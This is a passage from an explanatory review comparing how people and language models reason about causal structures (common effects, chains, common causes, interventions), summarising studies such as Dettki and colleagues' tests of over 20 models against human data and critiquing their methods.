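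Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used this measure on everyday inferences, such as how likely traffic is to be worse than usual after an accident on the highway. For each of 210 items, they collected ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 from 25 to 30 people, and 30 ratings from each of eight models. They also had new participants rate 30 of the items to see how far apart two groups of people would be. The models were much further from the original group than the new participants were. Combining all the models' answers narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

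Part of the distance came from the models' lack of variation. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on every item, and changing the temperature didn't produce human-like variation in any model. The comparison is partly unequal, because 30 answers from one model are more like 30 answers from one person than answers from 30 people. The experiment in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* is a closer match, because each person answered each type of question 20 times. Two answers from the same person typically differed by 11 to 14 points, and some people's answers formed two separate clusters.

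*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) sorts answers into ten buckets before measuring the distance. If each bucket covers 10 points, answers of 41 and 49 count as identical, so a violation as large as the students' can go undetected.

Even without buckets, comparing one question at a time ignores how each person's answers relate to one another, so it can't show whether an average MV comes from most people or only a few. Researchers can calculate MV for each person to find out, then compare the distribution of those values with the model's.

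### How reliable are the human data?

A model can't be expected to match the random variation in people's answers. To estimate how large that variation is, researchers can split the participants into two random halves and correlate the halves' average answers. The full group's averages contain less noise than each half's, so if this correlation is r, their estimated reliability is 2r / (1 + r). The highest correlation to expect from a perfectly consistent model is roughly the square root of that reliability.

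For example, if the halves correlate at .80, the reliability is .89 and the ceiling is .94. A model that correlates at .85 with people has reached about 90% of that ceiling. In Kamath and colleagues' study, average ratings from two new groups correlated at .98 and .97 with the original ones, so noise in the human ratings hardly limited the models' scores.

The strongest models in Dettki's comparison all levelled off at a correlation of about .85 with people's answers, which Dettki interprets as the limit set by human variability. But this could also be because the models give similar answers and so differ from people in the same ways. A split-half estimate from the students' data would help decide between these explanations.

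EA and MV need their own reliability estimates because the difference between two noisy answers contains the noise of both. If the 48 students' answers varied as much as those in the repeated-answer experiment, and each student's MV came from a single pair of answers, the group's average MV would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Their average of about 9 points would then be clearly above zero, but a model's MV of 5 points would be too close to that average to establish a difference.

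## Do language models make the same mistakes with two causes of one effect?

Most language models don't make the same mistakes as people. When a story describes two independent causes of one effect, they treat the causes as independent and explain away more strongly than people do. A minority, mostly small or older models, make errors like people's. Irrelevant text in the prompt brings some of these errors back.

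In a series of studies, Hanna Dettki and coauthors gave language models the questions that 48 students had answered from a causal description alone in Rehder and Waldmann's common-effect experiment.

### Four models and eleven questions

In the first study, Dettki and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt introduced a field (economics, meteorology or sociology), described three variables and the two causal links between them, and gave an observation. The models were told to answer with a probability from 0 to 100 and no explanation. The earlier task about urbanization, religion and mobility is one example.

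There were eleven types of question:

- Three ask how likely the effect is when neither cause, one cause or both causes are present.
- Two ask how likely one cause is when the other is present or absent and nobody has reported the effect. The difference between these answers is MV.
- Three ask how likely one cause is when the effect is present and the other cause is present, unknown or absent. These measure explaining away.
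- Three ask the same when the effect is absent.

Each of the three stories came in four versions, which varied whether high or low values acted as causes and effects.

Gemini's answers had the highest rank correlation with the students' (.76), followed by those of Claude (.68), GPT-4o (.66) and GPT-3.5 (.39). Rank correlations can hide the errors, however, and the models differed more in how they handled the two causes:

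| | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More causes present | Effect more likely | Effect more likely | Effect more likely | Effect more likely | Effect more likely |
| Effect unknown, second cause present instead of absent | First cause more likely | First cause much more likely | No change | No change | No change |
| Effect present, second cause found | First cause slightly less likely | First cause more likely | First cause slightly less likely | First cause more likely | First cause clearly less likely |
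| Effect present, second cause ruled out | First cause slightly more likely | Almost no change | First cause much more likely | First cause much more likely | Almost no change |

Only GPT-3.5 violated the Markov condition as the students did, and to a greater degree. The other three models gave each cause a probability of about 50%, regardless of the state of the other cause.

None of the models fully explained away. Gemini adjusted its estimate of the first cause when the second was present but hardly at all when it was absent, while GPT-4o and Claude did roughly the reverse. Some imbalance is correct, because ruling out a strong cause is more informative than finding it. In the net that best fits GPT-4o's answers, the probability of the first cause falls by about 13 points when the second is found and rises by about 21 points when it is ruled out. But Claude and GPT-3.5 judged the first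 cause more likely when the second was found, which no such net implies.

### What the fitted nets show

Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal Bayes net with the logistic rule to each set of answers. The table shows the average fitted parameters, converted into probabilities. The last column shows how far the net's predictions were from the answers on average.

| | Base rate of each cause | Effect, neither cause | Effect, one cause | Effect, both causes | Average miss (points) |
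|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | .53 | .23 | .71 | .95 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | .84 | .64 | .85 | .95 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | .44 | .12 | .79 | .99 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .56 | .20 | .76 | .98 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .55 | .23 | .87 | .99 | 10.2 |

GPT-3.5's answers imply that the effect usually happens even without either cause, so the effect is weak evidence for either cause. The other models' answers imply stronger causes than the students' answers do.

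A net fits GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini better than it fits the students, partly because the researchers fitted a separate net to each student. An individual's answers contain slips that average out across a group, and a single net fits the students' combined answers very well.

The mutation sampler, which attributes human errors to short runs of imagined cases, didn't improve the fit for GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. Their best-fitting runs had 26 to 44 samples, compared with 3.7 for the students, and runs that long mostly remove the bias from typical starting states. The sampler fit GPT-3.5 better than the net did, but with a run of 38 samples and a slightly negative causal strength. GPT-3.5 shared the students' violation, but its best fit didn't have the short runs that may explain theirs.

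These results come from the published version of the study. An earlier draft reported instead that Gemini treated the causes as related and failed to explain away, and that GPT-4o treated them as slightly opposed. This change is a reason to be cautious about any single model's result.

### More than 20 models in eight conditions

The later comparison covers 24 models released between March 2023 and August 2025:

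- **OpenAI:** GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o1, o1-mini, o3, o3-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1
- **Google:** Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The GPT-5 models have a setting for how much they reason internally before answering. Counting each setting separately gives 32 entries. The results may not apply to newer models.

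Dettki reported this comparison in a master's thesis and then in a short paper in December 2025. Dettki and colleagues published a fuller paper in February 2026, and the abstract of *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* seems to describe the same work. All four use the same questions and students, and apparently much the same model answers, so they are best treated as one study.

The researchers varied the prompts in three ways, which gives eight conditions:

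- **Real or meaningless names.** Half of the conditions used the original stories. The others replaced the variables with random strings of ten characters, so a prompt might state that "High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8".
- **Clean or padded prompts.** Padded prompts contained irrelevant text, either nonsense Latin or sentences from another story. A weather prompt might include a remark about interest rates and retirement.
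- **Direct or chain-of-thought prompting.** Only the instruction about how to answer changed.

All the prompts kept the students' instruction that each cause can bring about the effect independently.

According to Dettki's thesis, padding increased the average direct prompt from 268 to 311 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) in the original stories, but from 134 to 434 in the stories with meaningless names. The original stories had padding only in the sentences about the causal links, while the meaningless ones also had it in the descriptions of the variables. If models do worse on padded prompts with meaningless names, the amount of padding may be the reason.

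### How many models share the human errors?

With the original stories and direct prompting, Dettki found some explaining away in 27 of 30 cases, and in 24 it was stronger than in the students. The 30 cases seem to be the students plus 29 models or settings. Five of the models explained away less than the students: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano at its lowest reasoning setting, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku. About 59% had an explaining-away (EA) level above .30, which is three times the students' level.

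The text of the December 2025 paper seems to give the students' EA as zero in one place and .09 in another. Zero can't be right, because the number of models above the students differs from the number above zero. The thesis gives .099, and Dettki and colleagues also put it at about .1.

GPT-4o has one of the highest EA levels in this comparison, although in the first study it barely lowered its estimate when the second cause was present. Much of the difference probably comes from the measure. The first study measured the response to finding the second cause separately from the response to ruling it out. The later graphs show only the total difference between those two cases, so a model can score highly by responding to just one of them. The text of the thesis, however, defines explaining away as only the fall in the estimate when the second cause is found.

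Most models also respected independence. The typical size of MV was .01, compared with about .10 for the students. Under direct prompting with the original stories, Dettki counted eight violations larger than .05. The thesis ranks Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku as worse than the students. It also reports that 94% of the models respected independence, but a model had to do so in only one of its conditions to be counted.

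### What different models' answers look like

The table below gives the thesis's figures for the original stories. All columns are for direct prompting except the second, which gives rank correlations with people under chain-of-thought prompting. The leak, strengths and R² come from noisy-OR nets fitted to the answers. The last column is the EA that each fitted net implies, which can differ from the EA in a model's actual answers. It is averaged over the two causes if their strengths differ.

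| | Correlation, direct | Correlation, chain of thought | Leak | Causal strengths | R² on left-out questions | EA implied by the net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .85 | .83 | .00 | .98 | 1.00 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .78 | .82 | .01 | .95 and 1.00 | .97 | .56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .83 | .83 | .19 | .74 | .94 | .28 |
| Students | – | – | .24 | .63 | .94 | .19 |
| GPT-4 | .67 | .79 | .01 | .13 and .90 | .63 | .30 |
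| Claude 3 Haiku | .66 | .69 | .35 | .57 | .58 | .10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .68 | – | .61 | .44 | .57 | .02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .34 | .85 | .54 | .41 | .28 | .04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro treats the stated causes as almost certain to produce the effect and everything else as irrelevant. Under those assumptions, an EA of about .5 is correct. Claude Opus 4.1 is much closer to the students in how much it allows for unmentioned causes, so not every recent model treats the causal links as strict rules.

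Weak explaining away is less clearly an error for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for the students. The model's leak of .61 means that the effect usually happens even when neither cause is present, so the model should explain away very little. The students' leak was only .24, and they explained away about half as much as their own net implies. GPT-3.5 Turbo's clearer error is its Markov violation, which was positive in every condition and would be an error whatever the leak.

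Claude 3 Haiku makes human-like errors on both measures, but its answers are much less consistent than the students'. A net predicts its left-out answers with an R² of .58, compared with .94 for the students. Its errors may therefore come partly from a general failure to connect one question with another.

Some models treat the two causes very differently, unlike the students as a group. In GPT-4's fitted net, one cause has a strength of .13 and the other .90. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's, the strengths are .28 and .77. When the variables had meaningless names, GPT-4's weaker strength rose to .81, so GPT-4 probably discounted one of the stated links because of background information about interest rates or urbanization. This would be a different error from the human one, but GPT-4's net fits too poorly to confirm it.

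### Meaningless names

Replacing the names changed the overall results very little. Under direct prompting, the share of models that explained away more than the students was 79% with the original stories and 80% with meaningless names. The share with an EA above .30 rose from 59% to 60%.

The models therefore don't need familiar facts about economies or weather to solve these problems. This also makes it less likely that they are repeating answers from published versions of the experiment. But Dettki points out that companies may have trained some models on problems with nonsense names, and they don't publish their training data.

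Some individual models did change when the names became meaningless. Claude 3.5 Haiku's leak rose by about .20, and the strength of its stronger cause fell by about .35. Gemini 2.5 Pro's parameters changed by less than .02.

Knowledge of a subject had no clear effect within the original stories either. Each model's answers had similar distributions in economics, meteorology and sociology. Comparing distributions would miss some differences, though, because two sets of answers can have the same distribution even if the model explains away in only one of them. For weaker models, the correlation with people's answers did vary by subject. For GPT-5 nano at its lowest reasoning setting, it was .52 in economics and .13 in sociology.

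### Irrelevant text

Padding the prompts with irrelevant text impaired the models' reasoning more. Dettki and colleagues found that many models explained away less on padded prompts and violated independence more often, though still less than people did. For example, GPT-4's fitted leak rose from almost zero to .28 when the original stories were padded. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again almost unaffected.

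The thesis reports that, with padding, the share of models that explained away more than the students fell from 73% to 62% with the original stories, and from 80% to 64% with meaningless names. (The 73% seems to come from a slightly different count than the 79% above.) These drops probably exaggerate the effect of padding, because the padded tests left out o3, o3-mini and the GPT-5 models' higher reasoning settings, most of which explained away strongly on clean prompts. About 30 models or settings were tested on clean prompts, but only 20 on padded versions of the original stories and 14 on padded prompts with meaningless names. A fair estimate would use only the models tested on both kinds of prompt.

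Even so, the effect is probably real, because the thesis also compares the same models with and without padding and finds changes in their fitted parameters, some of them large.

### Written and internal reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting helped most where direct answers were poor. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with people rose from .34 to .85. The lowest R² on left-out questions rose from .28 to .69, while the median rose only from .933 to .941. Every model tested on the original stories with chain-of-thought prompting showed at least some explaining away, and the method also restored most of the explaining away that models lost on padded prompts.

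Reasoning in writing had little effect on the best models and sometimes made judgments slightly worse. With it, GPT-4o and o3-mini explained away a little less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violation grew.

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were exceptions. On padded prompts with meaningless names, written reasoning raised their fitted leaks by more than .80 and sharply lowered their causal strengths. These results suggest that both models stopped treating the stated causes as important, but the fits may rest on few answers, because neither model appears in the thesis's statistical tests for that condition.

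The GPT-5 models provide a cleaner comparison, because the same model answered the same direct prompts with different amounts of internal reasoning:

| Model and reasoning setting | Correlation with people | Leak | Average causal strength | R² on left-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal | .38 | .48 | .23 | .47 |
| GPT-5 nano, low | .76 | .19 | .70 | .95 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium | .79 | .10 | .84 | .96 |
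| GPT-5 nano, high | .78 | .10 | .93 | .98 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | .63 | .20 | .48 | .47 |
| GPT-5 mini, low | .81 | .08 | .85 | .92 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | .81 | .05 | .84 | .93 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | .81 | .04 | .86 | .92 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first step, from minimal to low. At the minimal setting, GPT-5 nano explained away less than the students did, and at every higher setting it explained away more. We should expect this if small models' errors come from too little computation, but people's errors don't reliably shrink with extra time or thought.

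The table also shows that "direct prompting" is a misleading label for reasoning models. The prompt stops them from writing out an explanation, but they may still reason internally before giving a number. A tester who wants a model's first response has to turn that reasoning off, or set it as low as possible.

### Do unmentioned causes count?

The most serious objection is that the prompts don't say whether anything besides the two stated causes can produce the effect. Retirement savings can rise for many reasons other than low interest rates and small trade deficits. A student who remembers these other reasons should explain away less than a model that assumes the two stated causes are the only ones, and neither is making a mistake. Dettki and colleagues accept that this could account for part of the difference between people and models.

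The objection weakens the claim that models explain away better than people, but not the result on independence, because the two causes should be independent whatever the leak. An unmentioned cause would matter to that result only if it affected both stated causes. Students may have imagined such a cause, though the four versions of each story make this explanation less likely.

The objection also can't account for all of the students' weak explaining away, which falls short even of what their own fitted net implies.

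Adding a sentence to the prompt could settle the question. One version would state that nothing else can cause the effect, and another that other causes are common. If models and people differ only in what they assume, their explaining away should become more similar when both read the same sentence. Dettki suggests instead checking whether models mention other causes in their written reasoning.

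### Did people and models take the same test?

The students answered on a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle and made their explaining away look weaker. In the published study of four models, the students' answers spanned 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o, 92 for Gemini, 76 for Claude and 54 for GPT-3.5.

A rough calculation suggests that this isn't enough to explain the results. Even if the slider was the only reason that the students' range was narrower than GPT-4o's, stretching their answers to GPT-4o's range would raise their EA from .10 to about .14, far below the .30 that more than half of the models exceeded. A pull towards 50 also can't create a Markov violation.

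The students also prepared differently from the models. They studied the causal story and completed a test on it, then answered all the questions in random order with a diagram of the causes on the screen. The models got the whole story and one question in a single text prompt, with no diagram and no memory of earlier questions.

Some of these differences favoured the students. They had a diagram and could check new answers against old ones, while the models had to be consistent without knowing the other questions. But seeing many similar questions may have led the students to think that every changed fact mattered, which would produce a Markov violation. Researchers could test this by giving each person a single question, or by giving a model all the questions in one conversation. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as equivalent input for a model.

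The number of answers differs too. Asking about each cause in turn makes 20 questions from the eleven types, or 240 across the 12 versions. The thesis records about 240 answers for most models, so they seem to have answered each question once. One answer is reasonable at temperature 0, but the GPT-5 models don't have a temperature setting, and a single answer per question can't show how much their answers vary.

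No people took the tests with meaningless names or padding, so the human level in those comparisons is always the 48 students' result on the original stories. The study shows that irrelevant text makes some models' answers worse, but it might worsen people's answers more. Only the results for the original stories compare people and models directly. Dettki describes collecting the missing human answers as relatively straightforward.

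## What do models do with chains and common causes?

The tests in the previous section all used common effects. People also fail to screen off in chains and common causes, but few researchers have tested language models on these two structures. Their questions were mostly about the links themselves, such as how strong a link is or whether it is direct.

### One link in three stories

A chain A → B → C and a common cause A ← B → C can describe exactly the same probabilities. The probability of any combination of values is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B) in the chain and P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B) in the common cause. These products are equal because the first two terms of each multiply to the probability of A and B together. The last term, P(C | B), describes the link from B to C and is the same in both. If the probabilities are the same, someone who rates this link differently in the two structures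 must be responding to something other than the probabilities, such as the direction of the other arrow.

Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024), in *Chain Versus Common Cause*, tested whether people do this. They recruited 329 people online and kept 323 after screening out careless answers. In the chain version of one story, high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation. In the common-cause version, loan defaults lead separately to high interest rates and to inflation. A control group read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. All three groups rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely it is that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. The other two stories were about aliens and about the criminalization of sex work.

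Three theories predict different results:

- In the dilution theory, which Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann propose in *The Perceived Dilution of Causal Strength*, people imagine causal power as something like water flowing through pipes. A cause with two effects has less power for each, so the link should seem weakest in the common cause.
- In Sussman and Oppenheimer's boon-bane theory, a cause of several harms seems more powerful than a cause of one, while the reverse is true for benefits. The final effect was harmful in every story, so the link should seem strongest in the common cause.
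- In the mechanism theory, people see the middle of a chain as the mechanism through which the first cause works, and they trust mechanisms more than mere correlations. The link should seem strongest in the chain and equally strong in the other two versions.

People rated the link 8.7 points higher in the chain than in the common cause, and 7.5 points higher than when it appeared alone. Ratings for the link in the common cause and alone did not differ reliably. Of the three theories, only the mechanism theory fits this pattern, and it was the only one whose prediction the researchers had not registered in advance.

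The evidence for both differences is weak. They were statistically significant, but each has a margin of error of about 6 points. The Bayes factors were 0.71 and 0.86, and values below 1 favour no difference, though these do so only slightly. Experiments with 3,733 people support the dilution theory, so this result is also a poor reason to give it up. Those experiments compared causes of one effect with causes of three, so the dilution with only two effects may be too small for this study to detect.

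The higher rating for chains isn't a Markov violation as defined here, although Keshmirian and colleagues describe it as a violation of normative reasoning. The question did not say whether interest rates were high, so nobody could misuse that fact. A person could rate the link at 70 in the chain and 62 in the common cause, and still ignore interest rates in both stories after learning about the defaults. The stories also gave no probabilities, so people who read different stories could reasonably assume different strengths for the link.

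The researchers suggest how a Markov violation could raise the rating of the second link. In their "causal relay" hypothesis, the first cause in a chain passes some of its strength on to the second link, even though B should screen it off. Only the second link should then seem stronger than usual, whereas the mechanism theory predicts that both links should. Participants rated only the second link, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

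### The same ratings from three older models

Keshmirian and colleagues gave the same stories to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers used 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2 (halved for Luminous) and collected 100 answers for each combination of model, temperature and condition.

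Averaged over all settings, the models rated the link at 67.6 in the chain, 64.9 in the common cause and 55.1 on its own. The table compares these differences with people's, using the researchers' statistical estimates where available.

| | Chain minus common cause | Chain minus link alone | Common cause minus link alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.7 | 7.5 | No reliable difference |
| Three models | 3.0 | 12.2 | About 10 |

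The models' preference for the chain over the common cause was about a third as large as people's. Unlike people, the models also rated the link about 10 points higher in the common cause than alone. None of the three theories predicts this pattern. The models may have rated a link higher because the story around it contained more causal statements. The differences between the models' averages were highly significant, but they came from thousands of repeated answers to the same three stories, so they are weak evidence of how the models would treat other stories.

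The preference for chains also depended on temperature. At temperature 0, GPT-4 did not distinguish the chain from the common cause, and the other two models distinguished them only slightly. The models were most like people at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9.

A model can have a preference between the two structures that doesn't show in its answers at temperature 0. Suppose that a model answers 70 with probability .6 in both structures, and otherwise answers 80 in the chain and 60 in the common cause. At temperature 0 it always gives its most probable answer, 70, so the two structures look the same. At temperature 1 it draws answers according to these probabilities, and the averages are 74 for the chain and 66 for the common cause.

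A match found only at temperatures well above 1 is less convincing, because those temperatures make unlikely answers more common than they are under the model's own probabilities. The researchers compared temperatures by calculating the earth mover's distance between a model's answers for the chain and for the common cause. This distance can't be negative and grows with random variation. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, two batches of 100 will be about 3.6 points apart on average even when the structure has no effect on the model's answers. Some of the rise in distance with temperature is therefore due to noise. Trying 21 temperatures also makes it likely that a model's answers will resemble people's at some of them by chance.

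The averages in the table are better evidence because they keep their sign. They suggest that these models leaned slightly towards chains, but not that the models shared the human pattern.

### Direct and indirect links

The more recent *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested which causal links 12 open-weight models accept. The models, which anyone can download and run, came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. They had about 4 to 72 billion parameters, so they don't represent the strongest models available. The questions covered every pair of variables, in both directions, from six published causal diagrams on subjects from lung disease to river ecology. For each pair, the model answered whether A causes B and gave its confidence that the link is direct. With five versions of the prompt, this came to about 2.5 million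 questions.

The models said yes far too often, especially when the two variables had some other causal relation:

| Relation in the published diagram | Questions | Wrongly answered yes | Wrongly answered yes with confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B only indirectly | 161,520 | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| B directly causes A | 29,559 | 36.0% | 30.4% |
| Any other pair without a direct link | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 22.1% |

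One diagram, with 186 variables from a test of muscles and nerves, supplied more than 80% of the questions and so dominates these percentages. But the higher error rate for indirect links appeared in all six diagrams, and the higher rate for reversed links in five. High confidence did not indicate a correct answer, since the models gave a confidence of at least 80 for 81% of their errors on indirect links and 85% of their errors on reversed ones.

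The errors on indirect links are partly due to how the question is asked. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chain in which smoking causes lung damage, which causes respiratory disease. Smoking is a direct cause of the disease only if lung damage is not one of the variables being considered. If the question names only smoking and the disease, even an expert who knows everything about the subject can't tell whether the link is direct.

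Kumar and colleagues' prompts named only two variables, and the main question was "Does A cause B?", without the word "directly". Some prompts also included worked examples. One example gave "yes" as the correct answer for smoking and lung cancer and explained it with a chain, in which tobacco damages lung tissue, "leading to malignant tumor formation". Prompts that combined worked examples with a request for reasoning produced the highest rates of confident errors.

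The researchers also tried a clearer question with four of the models, which had to choose between "A directly causes B", "B directly causes A" and no direct link. The models still invented links, and in the largest diagram they did so for 13% to 91% of the pairs that had no direct link. This prompt again named only the two variables, so it didn't remove the ambiguity about indirect links. Reversed links are harder to explain by this ambiguity, because leaving out the middle variable doesn't make an effect look like a cause.

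People make similar mistakes when they judge pairs of variables. Vashishtha and colleagues asked 15 people with some scientific training, but none in causal reasoning, to judge the causal links in small diagrams. In one diagram, pollution and smoking cause cancer, which causes breathlessness and a positive X-ray. An expert who answered yes for every true cause, direct or indirect, would add four extra arrows, from pollution and smoking to the two signs of cancer. The participants' diagrams needed 4.3 corrections on average, and GPT-3.5's needed 6. Most of the participants' errors could therefore come from how the question was asked, though the total doesn't show which links they got wrong.

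### What a wrong arrow implies

An arrow in the wrong place changes what a model should conclude from evidence. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a chain in which exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test. If A is exposure, B is infection and C is the test, each error has a different consequence:

| Arrows the model reports | Independence they imply |
|---|---|
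| A → B → C (correct) | A and C, once B is known |
| A → B → C and A → C | None |
| A ← B → C (first link reversed) | A and C, once B is known |
| A → B ← C (second link reversed) | A and C, while B is unknown |

If a model adds a direct link from exposure to the test, it can let exposure affect its estimates for infected patients without contradicting its own diagram, as people can with theirs. Reversing the first link turns the chain into a common cause, which implies the same independence. Reversing the second turns it into a common effect, so exposure and the test should be unrelated until someone learns whether the patient is infected.

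If a model answers yes to both directions of a link, the arrows form a loop, so the graph is not a causal Bayes net. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about pairs of variables from a 20-variable diagram, its answers formed more than 3,000 loops.

Kumar and colleagues' results are less informative about common causes. The equivalent error there is to draw an arrow between two effects of the same cause, such as a fever and a cough. The study counts these pairs among the 2.3 million "other" ones, so it doesn't show how often the models made this error.

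### From "A causes B" and "B causes C" to "A causes C"

People who hear that A causes B and B causes C readily infer that A causes C. Early language models were less consistent. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), when asked whether A causes C, GPT-4 answered that it does, indirectly through B, GPT-3 answered that A and C might be unrelated, and Luminous answered no.

The inference from A to C is always valid if causes always produce their effects, but if they only make their effects more likely, it needs the Markov condition, which here means that B screens off A from C. Suppose half of all cases have B and half have C, B occurs in .75 of cases with A, and C occurs in .75 of cases with B and .25 of cases without it. If B screens off A from C, the probability of C given A is .75 × .75 + .25 × .25, or .625. If it doesn't, A and C could be unrelated even though all of these probabilities stay the same.

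von Sydow, Meder and Hagmayer (2009), in *A Transitivity Heuristic of Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, used data of this second kind. Students saw 40 microbes at three stages of development. Microbes that produced one substance at the first stage (A) usually produced another at the second (B), and those usually produced a third at the last stage (C). But exactly half of the microbes with A went on to produce C, the same share as among those without A. The students rated the relation between A and C from −100 to +100, where 0 was correct and +24 was the answer from chaining the two links. Control groups saw only the data on A and C.

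| | Students | Average rating, saw all three stages | Average rating, saw only A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: stages shown in pairs | 62 | +25 | −12 |
| Experiment 2: all stages shown together, then removed | 64 | +26 | −10 |
| Experiment 3: all stages in view during the rating | 64 | +17 | −9 |

Students who saw the middle stage judged that A tends to lead to C, even with the contrary data in front of them. In *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains*, von Sydow, Hagmayer and Meder (2016) found the same distortion in two more experiments. They concluded that people make these judgments by combining the data with inferences from a chain of causal links.

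The researchers interpret this as a sign that people assume the Markov condition. But these students never judged C with both A and B known, so the experiments don't show that they would have ignored A. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that people violate the condition. A general expectation that causally connected things occur together could produce both the transitive inference and the failure to screen off.

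Kumar and colleagues' models made a different mistake from these students. In the published diagrams, A influences C through B, so the models were right to infer that A causes C and wrong only in calling the link direct. The students inferred a relation that their data ruled out. A fair comparison would give a language model the 40 microbes as written records and ask it about A and C.

### The missing test of screening off

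As of December 2026, no published study seems to have given language models true screening-off questions and compared their answers with those of people who did the same task. Such a question states that the shared cause or middle link is present, then varies whether the further variable is present. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their first study left out other structures that psychologists have tested people on.

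*Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the nearest alternative, in which a program asks a language model whether two variables are independent given others and removes the link between them if the answer is yes. The method recovered the correct diagram in a small example about a burglary. But a model may correctly state that two variables are independent and still change its estimate of one based on the other, just as people can draw a correct diagram and then make judgments that contradict it.

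Good results on common effects don't show that a model will do well on chains and common causes, either. When the effect is unknown, a model can respect the independence of its causes by answering 50 every time. Three of the first four models that Dettki and colleagues tested did roughly this. When a common cause is known, the model has to predict one effect from the state of the cause and ignore the state of the other effect, which may be harder.

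It is also unknown whether models' answers depend on mechanisms as people's do. Ambuehl and colleagues report that in Park and Sloman's experiments, people who knew that a cause was present gave one of its effects an average probability of 75.8%. This fell to 66.5% when they learned that a second effect, which shared a mechanism with the first, was absent.

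## Do people and models tell acting from observing?

People usually tell acting from observing, but not completely. When they predict the result of an action, they still give some weight to evidence that the action has made worthless. Researchers know much less about language models, because few have tested the models with the questions psychologists use.

The tasks in the earlier sections mostly described observed facts. A causal Bayes net also predicts what happens when somebody changes a variable.

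### Cutting the arrows

Suppose again that a virus has a base rate of .50 and causes fever and cough, each with a strength of .67 and a leak of .33. The probability of fever is then .78 in patients with the virus, .33 in patients without it and .55 overall.

A doctor who hears a patient cough has evidence of the virus, and the probability that the patient has it rises from .50 to .70. The probability of fever is therefore .70 × .78 + .30 × .33, or about .65.

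Now suppose the doctor makes the patient cough by blowing pepper into the air. The cough comes from the pepper, so it isn't evidence about the virus. To calculate the effect of an intervention, we delete every arrow that points into the variable being set, keep the other arrows, and work out the probabilities as before. Without the arrow from virus to cough, the probability of the virus stays at .50 and the probability of fever stays at .55.

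| Judgment | Cough or virus observed | Cough or virus produced or prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough present | .65 | .55 |
| Fever, cough absent | .44 | .55 |
| Virus, cough present | .70 | .50 |
| Fever, virus present | .78 | .78 |

The last row is the same in both columns because no arrow points into the virus. A researcher who infects volunteers should expect as much fever among them as among people who caught the virus naturally.

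The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this deletion "graph surgery" and writes the second column as P(fever | do(cough)). The rule assumes an ideal intervention, which fixes the variable completely, is unrelated to other causes of the predicted event, and affects that event only through the variable. A cough medicine that also lowers temperature breaks the last condition. Random assignment is a common way to meet the second. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a military draft lottery, which cuts military service off from its usual causes, such as social background.

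In the virus example, the probability of fever differs by only 9 points between observing a cough and causing one. One person's answers to the same question can vary by more than that, so experimenters usually choose stronger causal links.

### Predictions from the same data

Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested whether people can predict the results of actions after seeing only observations. In their second experiment, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan. The others learned that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan.

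Both groups then studied the same 20 chimpanzees. Eight had high levels of all three substances, eight had normal levels, and four had a mix. The students estimated how many of 20 new chimpanzees would have high xanthan if a doctor found their sonin to be high or normal. They also estimated how many would have high xanthan if a doctor raised or lowered their sonin by inoculation.

| Sonin is | Common cause: average answer (correct) | Chain: average answer (correct) |
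|---|---|---|
| Found to be high | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Found to be normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Raised | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Lowered | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

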